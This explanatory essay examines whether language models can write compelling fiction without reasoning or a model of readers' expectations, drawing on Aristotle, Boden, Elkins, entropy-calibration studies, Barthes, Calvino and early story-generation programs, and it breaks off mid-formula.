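# Can language models write compelling fiction without reasoning or a sense of what surprises readers?

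## The argument and what its terms mean

Literary scholars, computer scientists and fiction writers disagree about whether language models can write compelling fiction. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models and can produce a grammatical story in seconds, but the dispute is over whether the story can hold a reader. In January 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the literary scholar Angus Fletcher published what he called a logical proof that computers will never read or write literature, in the journal *Narrative*. Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins replied in the same journal a year later, and the blog post *Can computers do narrative?* (2022) lists the whole exchange.

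One common argument against the models goes like this:

1. Compelling fiction must be coherent, and it must contain new, intriguing ideas that its readers did not expect.
2. Coherence takes reasoning.
3. A surprising idea takes a model of what readers expect.
4. Language models have neither.
5. So language models cannot write compelling fiction.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Given the first three premises, a sceptic only has to show that language models lack one of the two abilities, while a defender who disputes the fourth has to show that they have both. *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels* (Fletcher, 2021), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, based its case only on a lack of reasoning. Fletcher held that literature has "an engine of causal reasoning" at its core, which computers lack.

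### Where the first premise comes from

Aristotle wrote in the *Poetics* that tragedy stirs the most pity and fear when events happen "unexpectedly but at the same time consequentially", in Anthony Kenny's translation. By "consequentially" he meant that events should happen because of earlier ones, not just after them. He thought the worst plots were "episodic", with events that follow one another without necessity or probability. By his test, an incident that can be removed or moved without disturbing the whole is not part of it.

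Aristotle's example of a good turn is the messenger in *Oedipus*, who comes to free Oedipus of his fears about his mother but does the opposite by revealing who Oedipus is. In another of his examples, a statue of a man named Mitys falls on Mitys's murderer and kills him. This was presumably chance, but Aristotle thought it astonishing because it seemed to happen on purpose. So the audience has to see a connection between events, whatever produced it. A story is coherent, in this sense, if its events fit together and follow from one another, at least in hindsight.

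Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, calls the same demand "narrative causation". Events should feel surprising when they happen and inevitable in hindsight. Her example of the romance novel shows that this has little to do with hiding the ending. Readers know from the first page that the couple will end up together, but they cannot see how two people so badly matched could get there. A narrative surprise, then, is a turn that the reader did not expect and that makes sense afterwards.

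None of this requires a new idea. The Greek tragedians kept writing about the same few families, and Aristotle advised them not to change the main events of the traditional stories. The demand for novelty comes from the modern study of creativity. The philosopher Margaret Boden called people creative if they can produce things, such as poems, theories or recipes, that are "new, surprising, and valuable". In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, Boden (2010) distinguished two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative (P-creative) if it is new to the person who has it, as when a child works out something that has been in textbooks for years. It is historically creative (H-creative) if, so far as we know, nobody has had it before.

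The first premise is about readers, so neither sense quite fits it. If a language model copied a plot twist from a forgotten magazine story, the twist would be new to almost every reader but not to the model or the world. Being new to the audience is therefore a third standard, and it is easier to meet than historical novelty. People who argue about machine fiction often switch between these two standards.

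Boden also argued that novelty is easy to produce. A computer can combine random ideas endlessly, but a combination is valuable only if there is an intelligible path between the ideas. Finding such paths takes a rich store of knowledge and subtle ways of making and judging links. In 2010 she thought computers would produce valuable new combinations only rarely. Training on enormous quantities of text has since supplied much of the knowledge, but whether it has also supplied the judgement is still in dispute. "Compelling" is also vague in the same way as "valuable", which *Computer models of creativity*, another of Boden's papers, allows to mean interesting, useful, beautiful or several other things.

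### How a language model writes a story

Suppose a language model has to supply the next word of this story: "Ruth came home from her husband's funeral and found the kettle warm. Someone was in the kitchen. It was her". (Real models work with tokens, which are often fragments of words, but whole words will do here.) The model might give "sister" a probability of 60%, "neighbour" 30% and "husband" 10%. These figures are invented, and they ignore the tens of thousands of other words in the vocabulary. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the word after that. It repeats this a few thousand times to produce a short story. Each draw affects the later probabilities, so if the program draws "husband", words about terror or a faked death become more likely.

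A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws unlikely words. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 "sister" rises to 78% and "husband" falls to 2%. At T = 2 "sister" falls to 47% and "husband" rises to 19%.

Raising the temperature doesn't make stories more surprising in the way readers like, because it makes every unlikely word more probable, including the senseless ones. Surprisal, the standard measure of unpredictability, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. In the example, "sister" has a surprisal of 0.7 bits and "husband" 3.3. If the model gives "trombone" one chance in a million, its surprisal is about 20 bits. Judged by surprisal alone, it would be by far the best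 twist. Elkins makes the same point with a cat that sits on a dragon where the reader expected a mat. The dragon carries more information in the technical sense, but that doesn't determine whether it matters to the story.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman reached this conclusion by considering what interests readers. In *What is interesting writing and can LLMs create it?* (2025), she observed that many strings would have zero probability in any large body of text and still bore everyone. Even among grammatical sentences, she wanted writing to be "surprising but with some underlying logic". She also gave an exception that interests her, a passage by Gertrude Stein that sounds like English but makes no clear sense. She found Claude's first imitation of it too coherent and thought its second relied on a single trick. One reader's judgment of two attempts by an early-2025 model is little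 evidence of what models can do. The Stein passage does limit the first premise, which is plausible for fiction that tells a story but much less plausible for experimental writing.

In the example of Ruth's kitchen, "husband" is a good twist only if the rest of the story makes it believable. Perhaps the coffin was closed, and the brother who identified the body owed the husband money. Some of those facts belong on earlier pages, which the model has already written and cannot revise in a single pass. *An Introduction to AI Story Generation* (Riedl, 2021) described language models as backward-looking because each word depends on the words before it, and nothing guarantees that the story is heading anywhere. Riedl, who had worked on story generation for nearly two decades, called the systems of that time "fancy babblers".

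A model that writes one word at a time can still plan ahead. Elkins cites research at Anthropic in which Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's internal activity while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began a line, it had already represented candidate rhyme words, and it then wrote the line to end on one of them. When the researchers suppressed the planned word, the model wrote the line to end on a different one. Elkins counts this as real planning but cautions that it extended only a line or two ahead, while a novel requires planning across chapters.

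How a model continues Ruth's story also depends on its training. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, treats the opening as a page from an existing book and continues it roughly as human writers in general might, well or badly. Post-training, often on human or machine preferences, turns the base model into an assistant. It can also raise the probability of "sister" from 60% to near certainty, a narrowing that *Generative AI mode collapse* describes as a loss of "creativity" or "diversity". A reasoning model has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It might begin by noting that the husband is alive, that the coffin was closed, and that the story should mention the coffin early. It still draws one word at a time, but every later probability now depends on the notes too, so a decision about the ending can shape the story's first sentence.

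### Testing for reasoning and for a reader model

This report defines reasoning by performance, as working out what follows from given facts in cases unlike those already seen. That is more useful here than asking whether the reasoning is *genuine*, which people who deny that language models reason often say it is not. If "genuine" means conscious, no experiment on stories will settle the matter. Boden similarly held that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer, and that one can still ask what they produce.

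Both halves of that definition suggest tests. If the model is working out what follows, a change in the facts should change its answer. If it is told that Ruth's kettle stays warm for a day, it should no longer infer from the warm kettle that anyone has been in the house. The second half excludes habit. A model trained on thousands of stories about faked deaths may include a closed coffin because such stories usually have one. It can copy that kind of coherence from earlier writers, so premise 2 applies at most to stories that depart from the ones they imitate. The better tests use invented rules or altered versions of familiar plots.

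A reader model is a representation of what a reader knows, expects and will feel at each point of a story. Riedl thought storytelling needed one, because the teller has to judge what to say and what to leave out. A simple version is easy to build. In a 2021 system by Lara Martin, a program kept a running list of what a reader could infer. It checked each sentence proposed by the language model GPT-2 against the list and rejected any whose preconditions the story had not met. For example, if Ruth's husband had died, a sentence in which he makes tea would fail the check.

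Nobody builds such a list into an ordinary language model, and Riedl saw the move to neural networks as a shift from modelling the reader to modelling the corpus. The two may be closer than that suggests, since probabilities learned from stories are expectations of a kind. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) uses language models to stand in for readers, though it argues that a story cannot be both surprising and coherent to a single reader model. To test whether a language model has a reader model, one can stop a story at several points, ask the language model what readers now suspect, and compare its answers with what human readers report there. This measures whether the model can predict readers, but a separate test is needed to show whether it uses those predictions when it writes.

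### Lacking the ability, not using it, not needing it

Suppose the model's story puts the sister in the kitchen, where the two women cry, drink the tea and forgive each other. The story would not be compelling, and one could give three different explanations why.

One explanation is that the model could not have done better, because it cannot work out what a living husband would imply or guess what readers will assume. People who hold that models lack what fiction requires give this explanation, and they accept all four premises. Another is that the model could have done better, but its training or the prompt steered it to the safest choice. People who hold that training hides models' abilities give this one, and they reject only premise 4.

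The remaining possibility is that fiction does not require the missing abilities. Premises 2 and 3 would then be false, and premise 4 could be true without preventing models from writing compelling fiction. *LLMs and Literature*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong, argues along these lines that a writer need not be irritated to write convincingly about irritation. It provisionally defines good writing as writing that makes the reader think or feel, whatever process produced it.

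We cannot tell from a dull story which of these is right. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failed test always shows a missing ability, when something incidental to the ability may have caused the failure. For example, a model may do badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, even though the probabilities it assigns to sentences contain the relevant knowledge. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating those probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Fiction has no equally clear measure of competence, which is part of why the argument continues.

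In practice, people also mix these claims. *AI can't write good fiction*, an essay from the months after DeepSeek-R1's release, complains that the model "isn't even trying", which sounds as if it has an ability it isn't using. In the comments, the essay's author goes further and says that current models fail to extract what makes very short fiction good, which is a claim that they lack the ability. The writer Gwern Branwen replied there that the test was unfair, since the prompt didn't ask for planning or revision and no human writes without them. Elkins, though sceptical about long fiction, similarly concedes that claims about what a model "cannot do" may be claims about how people have prompted and configured it.

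Better prompts and different training can help show whether a model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it. They are less useful for testing the claim that fiction doesn't need the ability. A model that failed tests of reasoning or of predicting readers' reactions, but wrote stories readers liked, would be better evidence for that claim. A single story by a language model that readers agreed was compelling would refute the argument's conclusion, but it wouldn't show which premise was false.

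## The view that models lack what fiction requires

Anyone who accepts all four premises of the argument has to say which ability language models lack and why better training will not supply it. The most detailed attempt is *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction? The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026). Elkins teaches at Kenyon College and was training GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the work of individual authors in 2020. She points out that Meta risked lawsuits to train its models on pirated novels and that training data usually determines what a model does well, yet models trained on thousands of novels still struggle to write one. She argues that this is because fiction has three requirements that current models are poorly designed to meet.

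### Elkins's three challenges

On this view, the first thing fiction requires is narrative causation, or surprise that seems inevitable in hindsight. Elkins illustrates it with *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy dismisses Elizabeth as "tolerable, but not handsome enough to tempt me", she finds him arrogant, and he is far above her in rank. About halfway through, she refuses his proposal and he answers her accusations in a letter. The letter shocks her because it shows that she has misjudged both Darcy and his charming enemy Wickham, but it is believable because Austen has already planted clues that Wickham is evasive. Darcy's later change of manners also surprises Elizabeth, although he has been good to his tenants all along.

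Austen could plant those clues because she knew what they were for. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, writes text in order, from start to finish. Elkins argues that this favours whatever is likely to come next over what the whole story needs. She compares plotting to an optimisation problem in which nobody can score the answer until it is complete. In her view, current systems cannot work backwards from an effect or keep several possible plots open until one proves both surprising and inevitable.

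Her next challenge, "informational revaluation", concerns details whose meaning changes later in the story. Wickham tells Elizabeth that he has no reason to avoid Darcy, and then stays away from the ball where they would meet. His absence looks like tact on a first reading, but like guilt after Darcy's letter. Elkins's own example is a dinner party in a mystery, which seems to be background until the murder, when the reader sees that it gave someone access and a motive. Other odd details never take on a new meaning, so a writer can't treat every unusual object as a clue. The barometer in a story by Flaubert, which the critic Roland Barthes made famous, only makes the room feel real.

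Elkins blames this difficulty on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word influences the next one in a transformer. She says it favours words that are frequent, recent or emphasised, and that the model cannot revise the weights when a later event shows that a minor detail mattered. The second claim is misleading, because a transformer computes new attention weights for every word it writes. When it reaches the letter, it can give Wickham's absence from the ball far more weight than before, although it doesn't change how it first represented that absence. The architecture lets models reweigh earlier details, so the question is how well they have learned to do it.

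Without help, language models often do a bad job of paying off early setups in a story. In *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut off summaries of novels just before an early setup paid off, and asked models to continue. Another model scored each continuation 1 if it implied the original payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted that payoff. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.57 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.66. The averages rose to 0.91 and 0.94 when the researchers added a program that kept a list of open setups, each with a trigger and a payoff.

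Most of that gain is unimpressive, because the program put the payoff into the prompt and the models only had to write it. The scoring also gave no credit for resolving a setup in a new way. A fairer test showed the system the story bit by bit and measured whether it recognised when each payoff was due. In that test, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate was 58% with a prompt that only mentioned the foreshadowing and 70% with the list. Yun and colleagues also found that models using the list attended more to the distant setup while writing the payoff, which is the reweighting that Elkins thought impossible.

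The last challenge is emotional. Since 2018 Elkins and her colleague Jon Chun have charted the sentiment of hundreds of novels by scoring passages as positive or negative and smoothing the scores into a curve. Even Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, which has little plot, produces a curve with clear peaks and valleys. Elkins concludes that a novelist has to arrange emotion in words, sentences, scenes and the whole book at once, so that the prose starts building towards a climax long before it arrives.

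As evidence that models fail at this, Elkins cites a reviewer's complaint that *Death of an Author*, a 2023 novella Stephen Marche produced with AI, had an "eerie placidity" even when something alarming was happening. She also cites a 2024 study in which Tian and colleagues found that model-written stories were uniformly positive and had little tension. When the researchers supplied explicit information about features such as story arcs and turning points, performance improved by more than 40%. Elkins takes this as a sign that the deficit is partly architectural, but it seems better evidence for the opposite, since the information helped without any change of architecture.

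### From a fundamental conflict to a practical obstacle

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Elkins says that narrative causation "fundamentally conflicts with the forward-generation logic of transformer architectures". In the July revision, Elkins calls this a practical obstacle and acknowledges that some failures may come from how people prompt and configure the models.

The revised claim is much easier to defend. Models can plan a rhyme before they write the line that ends on it, and a program can have a model draft a chapter, reread it and rewrite the opening. Human novelists also write one word after another, and they rely on revision to add what the ending needs earlier in the book. Even the March version suggested generating several plots and judging them once they were complete. Elkins reported that only an iterative method with a person involved had worked for her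 group. If a model can do the person's part, writing forwards is an obstacle only for stories written in a single pass.

But after this concession, she can no longer infer from "models write poor fiction" that "models lack what fiction requires", and Premise 4 depends on that inference. If a failure may be due to the prompt, even a low score on NoCha, the test of reasoning about whole novels that Elkins cites, doesn't show that an ability is missing. The argument still gives a good account of why long fiction is hard, and a reason to expect models to master it later than other kinds of writing.

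She had already conceded some of this in the March version. There she attributes part of the decline she saw after GPT-3 to safety training, instruction tuning and generic prompts, and writes that it is "hard to imagine AI limitations are permanent". She ends by warning that systems that master fiction could manipulate people on a large scale, which would be a pointless warning if transformers, or whatever replaces them, could never master it.

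### What a story holds back

A narrower sceptical argument is that planning a story differs from planning a computer program, so skill at one may not carry over to the other. A story leaves things out on purpose, and Vera Tobin argues in *Elements of Surprise* that it is a kind of confidence game. In Dickens's *Great Expectations*, for example, readers share Pip's mistaken belief that Miss Havisham is his secret benefactor until the truth comes out.

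Unlike a plan for a program, a plan for a story must cover what readers should not know yet and what they should wrongly believe in the meantime, as well as what happens. The hidden events in *Pride and Prejudice* are simple. Before the novel begins, Wickham tried to elope with Darcy's young sister for her money, but the effect depends on Elizabeth and the reader hearing Wickham's version first.

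This is a good reason not to infer from a model's success at coding that it can plot a novel, but a weaker reason to think that models can't learn to plot. An outline can easily specify that readers will learn about the elopement in chapter 35. It is harder to judge whether they will have guessed it by chapter 20. A programmer can test a program by running it, but only readers can show whether a secret was too obvious, and their reactions are slow and expensive to collect. So models probably get much less useful feedback on withholding information than on writing code.

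An older argument, from 2022, was that language models lacked a good enough model of the world to write compelling fiction. GPT-3 would contradict its own stories because it sometimes gave more weight to what is usually true than to what the story had established. For example, it might have Ruth glance at the clock after the story had said she was blind. Raising the temperature made such contradictions more common. This was a fair description of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. But the remedies proposed at the time included more data, training on images and video, and better ways of choosing words, so the argument was weak as a case against language models in general.

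### The argument from minimising surprise

The most general argument is based on how developers train language models. They adjust a model to predict human text as accurately as possible, so, according to the argument, its own writing must be unsurprising. That would explain complaints like the one in *AI can't write good fiction*, that a DeepSeek story used the most basic theme and the most basic metaphor for it.

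Versions of this argument appear in academic work. *Assistance Not Usurpation*, a paper on language models and human originality, says that models select the most probable continuation and so face an "insurmountable novelty ceiling". David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, said in the University of South Australia's 2025 announcement of his study that the creativity of language models cannot exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, the preprint of the study, places that limit at the boundary between everyday and professional creativity. According to PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity*, the reasoning is that an effective word has to be probable and a novel word improbable. For example, "mat" is an effective ending for "The cat sat on the", but it isn't novel.

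If a word's effectiveness is its probability *p*, its novelty is 1 − *p*, and its creativity is the product of the two, then creativity can't exceed 0.25, the value it reaches when *p* is one half. On that measure, finding Ruth's sister in the kitchen scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, much higher than finding Ruth's dead husband there, which scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The measure counts a word as effective only if it was likely beforehand, so it leaves no room for narrative surprise. The same ceiling would apply to Austen, because one can assign probabilities to her words too.

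The broader argument fails for a different reason. Training minimises surprisal, which measures how improbable human text is under the model, not how much the model's text surprises a reader. Suppose that human writers who began Ruth's story would continue with "sister" 60% of the time, "neighbour" 30% and "husband" 10%. A model with exactly those probabilities has an average surprisal of 1.3 bits on the human continuations. A model that gives them 95%, 4% and 1% has a worse average, 2.1 bits, because it assigns too little probability to "neighbour" and "husband". Its own continuations are very predictable, at 0.3 bits on average, but training would push its probabilities towards the human proportions.

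The general result is a standard identity:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

Here p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's. H(p, q) is the model's average surprisal on human text, which training minimises. H(p) is the unpredictability of human text itself, which training cannot change. D(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the human distribution, and it is zero only when the two are the same. At that point the model's own writing is exactly as unpredictable as human writing. A perfect predictor of novels would therefore write novels as surprising as the ones people write, with the same twists prepared in the same ways and just as often. (It would also write bad novels as often as people do.)

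Real models make small errors that can add up over a long text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a worst-case bound on the resulting mismatch. The bound grows with the length of the text, so it guarantees little about a novel, even for a very good predictor. For base models, the best evidence is that these errors make the text less predictable, whereas the sceptic's argument requires them to make it too predictable.

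In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Cao, Valiant and Liang gave base models from four families a prompt and the first 128 tokens of a human story from Reddit, then had them continue it for up to 1,024 tokens. Measured by the models' own probabilities, their writing was less predictable than the human stories, and the gap grew as the text went on. Braverman and colleagues had already reported this drift for GPT-2 in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). The likely cause is that a model occasionally generates something rare, has little training data on what follows, and accumulates errors as it continues. Larger models were hardly better. Cao and colleagues estimate that cutting the gap to a tenth for this kind of text would take ten billion times as much data.

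So the argument needs another premise, that something done *after* the model has learned to predict text makes its writing more predictable than human writing. Two obvious candidates are sampling and post-training. During sampling, developers commonly discard the least likely words, which keeps the text coherent but makes it less diverse. Post-training also reduces diversity, and Cao and colleagues found that it left the largest models with too little entropy. A comment under *LLMs and Literature* explains how post-training could make fiction dull. A model trained only to predict text still does rare things, though rarely. Post-training then penalises errors, many of which are rare, so the model learns to prefer the most common choice in its ideas as well as its spelling.

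*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) offers some support for this premise. Sui gave 28 models the beginnings of stories, many of them from the *New Yorker*, and compared each author's next sentence with the model's. Measured by the model's probabilities, the human sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the model's, and the gap was usually larger after post-training. For Gemma-3-4B on the *New Yorker* stories, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.9 after post-training.

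These ratios exaggerate the difference, because a model can predict its own writing more easily. When Sui had a different model score the output of four post-trained models, the human sentences were only 2% to 16% more surprising, though they were still clearly harder to predict from the story so far. Sui also found a ratio of about two for base models, which conflicts with Cao and colleagues' result. This may be partly because Sui tested single sentences, which leave less room for errors to build up, and used professional fiction from the *New Yorker*, which is unlike most of what a base model was trained on.

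Even if post-training is what makes models predictable, the sceptic still has to show that it inevitably has this effect. In Sui's tests, post-training did not significantly widen the gap for Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-Small-24B.

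## The view that fiction does not require it

One can hold that language models can write compelling fiction even if they neither reason nor know what readers expect. On this view, premises 2 and 3 are false because readers respond to the words on the page, not to what produced them. Literary theorists defended a similar view long before machines could write passable prose.

Barthes opens *The Death of the Author*, an essay from the late 1960s, with a sentence from Balzac about a castrato disguised as a woman, which praises "her" fears, whims and daring. Barthes asks whether the speaker is the story's hero, Balzac himself or the common wisdom of the time. He answers that nobody can know, and that the sentence reads perfectly well anyway. He calls a text "a tissue of citations" from earlier writing and argues that the reader, not the author, gives it unity. This could almost describe a language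 model. According to a review by REINCANTAMENTO, in *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need*, Leif Weatherby's *Language Machines* has recently revived the structuralist theory of signs to explain such models.

If the reader supplies the unity, perhaps the writer doesn't have to reason, but one of Barthes's own examples counts against this. He points out that Greek tragedy is full of words with two meanings, and that each character understands only one while the audience understands both. When Oedipus curses the killer of Laius, for instance, the audience knows that he is cursing himself, and Sophocles chose the words with that in mind. The example shows that an audience can understand a play without consulting its author, but not that the play could exist without someone who anticipated how the audience would understand it. Barthes also describes his reader as having no history or psychology,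 so his theory can't explain why some texts move people and others bore them. In an essay also titled *The Death of the Author*, Gass replied that Barthes was calling for the author's death rather than announcing it.

The LessWrong essay that defined good writing by its effect on readers argues more simply that a sunset over a lake can move people although nobody intended it to, so a text shouldn't need an intention behind it either. The writer Ted Chiang and others believe it does. The sunset is evidence against the claim that only communication can move us, but it is weaker evidence against premise 2, because a sunset has no plot that could fail to make sense. One commenter on the essay objected that people read *The Bell Jar* differently once they know that Sylvia Plath killed herself a month after it came out in Britain. Machine-written books have no author whose life could affect readers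 in this way, which is a real loss, but an anonymous novel can still be gripping.

### Calvino's machine

In his 1967 lecture "Cybernetics and Ghosts", later reprinted in *The Uses of Literature*, the novelist Italo Calvino imagined the first storyteller of a tribe. The storyteller had a few figures, such as a jaguar, a toucan and a brother-in-law, and a few things they could do, and kept recombining them into harmless tales until one struck the listeners as a terrible revelation.

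Calvino thought that a machine could do the recombining, and that human authors were already "writing machines" when their work went well. The poetic effect came when a person with an unconscious and a place in history encountered a particular permutation, and the machine would not have to know which one. He also guessed that the machine's "true vocation" would be for classicism, or traditional works that follow the rules, because he saw the wish for disorder as a human need. This guess has held up well as a prediction of how today's assistants write.

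Inframethodology's *Calvino's Ghosts*, a blog post on the lecture, notes that Borges had already rejected the idea of literature as a combinatorial game because a book is "more than a verbal structure". If only one permutation in a great many has the effect that Calvino described, somebody also has to find it, which is difficult in practice. Calvino mentions Raymond Queneau's *Cent mille milliards de poèmes*, a set of ten sonnets whose lines readers can swap to make 10¹⁴ different poems. Reading them all at one a minute would take about 190 million years.

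### Fiction without strict logic

Some kinds of writing don't need the coherence described in premise 2. If the story of Ruth's kettle were a dream, the kettle could be warm because the house had a fever, her husband could be sitting in the kitchen as a boy of six, and few readers would ask about the coffin.

The poet and MIT professor Nick Montfort argued in *Automatism for Digital Text Surrealists* (2024) that language models are best suited to Surrealism, whose founders tried to let the unconscious write without interference. He considers the models' output cohesive but not coherent, because the sentences fit together with no understanding behind them. He recommends base models, since post-training adds a "superego" that makes models compliant and dull.

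For example, Montfort had the base model GPT-NeoX continue the words "My biggest fear is that". In the poem, the fear is that somebody in the street will turn to the next person and ask, "Are you a dog?" The other person says no, and the first one says, "Oh." It's a good joke and needs no plot, but the poem is only about fifty words long, and Montfort doesn't mention whether he discarded other attempts.

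Surrealist prose can be held together by recurring images. The opening of André Breton and Philippe Soupault's *The Magnetic Fields*, which Montfort quotes, has almost no story, but it keeps returning to thirst, with drops of water, dry mouths and diluted drinks in cafés. A language model can probably imitate this quite well, because it has learned which words and images tend to occur together. Longer dreamlike fiction is harder to write that way. Kafka never explains why Gregor Samsa wakes up as an insect in *The Metamorphosis*, but most of what follows is logical. Gregor can't work, so his family loses his income and has to take in lodgers.

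For ordinary stories, Montfort (2025) is closer to the sceptics. *Generating Reports, Fiction, and Text That Sounds Good* describes writing fiction as imagining a world in which characters act and then narrating what happens there. He says a language model only finds a continuation that sounds right. When he gave the base model Mistral 7B the words "Once upon a time, a princess", it continued that she was born to poor but happy parents.

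The slip is revealing, but it is weak evidence about models in general, because Mistral 7B is small and Montfort limits his claim to models without further training or added components. The slip could also be a good opening, since a princess with poor parents is a puzzle that a writer could solve later. But a model that only generates what sounds right isn't particularly likely to resolve it, and a longer story will leave more such puzzles open. So the view that fiction doesn't require reasoning is most plausible for short and dreamlike pieces.

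### What people ask for

The view might also be right about readers who don't want much surprise. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English-language conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from between April 2023 and May 2024. The users got free access and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. The team sorted the conversations with a language model, after checking its labels against their own on a sample of 300. By their count, 34% of the conversations involved a request for fiction. About half of that fiction was fanfiction, and more than a quarter was sexually explicit.

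Two percent of the fiction users accounted for over 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

Many users asked for almost the same story again and again. The most prolific user started thousands of conversations with a scene in which Natsuki, a schoolgirl from a video game, goes into labour in a clubroom. Another requested dozens of versions of a time-travel story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who buys a scarf and stops her parents' forced marriage. Gupta and colleagues measured this repetition by grouping each user's near-identical opening prompts. Someone who opened ten conversations in the same way would have a repetition rate of 90%. The average rate was 42% among users with at least two fiction conversations and 85% among the ten most prolific.

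This is a problem for the first premise, at least as a claim about all readers. The person who asked for Meredith's story supplied the whole plot, including who the murderer was, so it could hardly have surprised them. The dialogue and wording changed from one version to the next. People also return to human-written fiction when they already know the plot. The researchers cite a study of audiobooks in which one listener played Stieg Larsson's *Dragon Tattoo* trilogy repeatedly, averaging more than five hours a day. They also argue that predictability isn't necessarily a flaw in genres such as erotica.

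So there is demand for generic, repetitive stories made to order, but this doesn't show that the stories were good. Nobody asked the users what they thought of them. A high repetition rate could mean that a user loved the story and wanted more, or that the model kept getting it wrong. The stories were also short, with replies averaging 385 words, and the users did much of the inventing themselves (half of their opening prompts were longer than about 100 words). Even if a story delighted the user who requested it, it might bore everyone else. Blind tests, in which readers don't know who or what wrote a text, are better evidence of quality.

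### Programs that had what models are said to lack

The sceptic argues that compelling fiction requires reasoning and a model of the reader. Older story programs are a test of whether these abilities are also sufficient, because researchers built both into the programs by hand.

James Meehan's TALE-SPIN (1977) reasoned about its characters' goals. It gave a character a goal, such as quenching its thirst, and searched for a way to achieve it. According to Riedl's primer in The Gradient, the program picked a script for each goal, and following the script could create new goals for the same character or for others. A thirsty ant, for example, first has to get near water and may need help getting there. Whether the ant gets any water depends on what the other animals know and how they feel about the ant, which the program also tracked.

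Montfort reprints half of a TALE-SPIN story in which George Ant walks to a river to drink and falls in. He wants to get back to the meadow and can't, so Wilma Bird picks him up in her claw and carries him there. Near the end we read: "George was devoted to Wilma. George owed everything to Wilma." Then she drops him onto the meadow, and the story ends. Every step has a reason, but the prose is flat and the program never returns to George's thirst.

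Critics have often found the program's failures just as interesting. In one famous story, an ant falls into a river and gravity drowns. Meehan had represented gravity as a character that pulls things down, so it ended up in the river too, and it drowned because it had no legs, wings or friends to get it out. The program's reasoning was valid, but one of its premises was absurd.

Later planners had similar limits. *Neural Story Planning* (2022) describes their plots as causally coherent but short and lacking in variety, because people had to write every possible action by hand. Brutus, a program from around 2000, produced much better stories. In one, a professor named Hart betrays his student Dave and then sits in his office, sad about Dave's failure and wondering how to help, so readers realise he has lied to himself. Grand Text Auto (2008) rates Brutus's prose and structure far above those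 of earlier systems, and adds that Brutus's makers, Bringsjord and Ferrucci, thought it impossible to simulate human creativity. Much of the judgement about what readers would notice presumably came from them.

TALE-SPIN had no model of the reader, but Prevoyant did. Byung-Chull Bae and Michael Young introduced it in *A Use of Flashback and Foreshadowing for Surprise Arousal in Narrative* (2008) and reported their main experiment in *A Computational Model of Narrative Generation for Surprise Arousal* (2014). Prevoyant didn't invent stories. It took a finished plot and changed the order of telling, in four steps:

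1. It looked for an important outcome whose causes it could leave out without creating a visible gap earlier in the story.
2. It checked whether the outcome would be unexpected. The reader model was a planning program with a reader's knowledge and a limit on how far it could search. If it found no way for the outcome to come about, the outcome counted as a surprise.
3. It put the missing causes straight after the outcome, as a flashback.
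4. It added a vague hint of the flashback earlier on.

In one of the test stories, a villain called Dr. Evil shoots the US President in the chest. The President falls, Dr. Evil laughs, and the President slowly stands up. The reader learns only then that a computer programmer named Tom had emailed a warning to the White House, and that the President had put on a bulletproof vest. In the version with foreshadowing, the sentence "Someone sends an e-mail" appears earlier.

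Bae and Young had 54 people read two stories each, told either in chronological order or in one of Prevoyant's versions. Since the events were the same, any difference had to come from how they were told. Readers found the rearranged stories significantly more surprising, so the reader model worked as intended. But they did not find them significantly more interesting or suspenseful, and they rated the versions with foreshadowing as the least coherent. A smaller pilot study had found a gain in interest, which this one didn't confirm. Some readers complained of clichés and thin motives, and found it implausible that Tom could simply email the President.

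These programs show that explicit reasoning and a reader model are not sufficient for compelling fiction. They can't show that these abilities are unnecessary, because the programs lacked so much else. They had very little knowledge, all of it written by hand, and TALE-SPIN's sentences were close to unreadable. Language models have wide knowledge and write fluent prose, so we can't infer from the old failures how well they would work when combined with explicit reasoning and a reader model.

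### Someone has to choose

Defenders of this view still have to explain how the good stories get separated from the bad ones. Calvino's storyteller told many tales before one of them worked. Suppose a language model writes 10,000 drafts without any idea of what readers want, and 1% of them happen to be compelling. The model has written 100 compelling stories, so the sceptic's conclusion is false, but a reader who picks up a draft at random will almost certainly be bored.

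Now add a selector that accepts 90% of the compelling drafts and 10% of the rest. It picks 90 good drafts and 990 others, so only about 8% of its picks are compelling. If it accepts just 0.1% of the rest, it picks the same 90 good drafts and about 10 others, and the share rises to 90%. In general,

share of compelling picks = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

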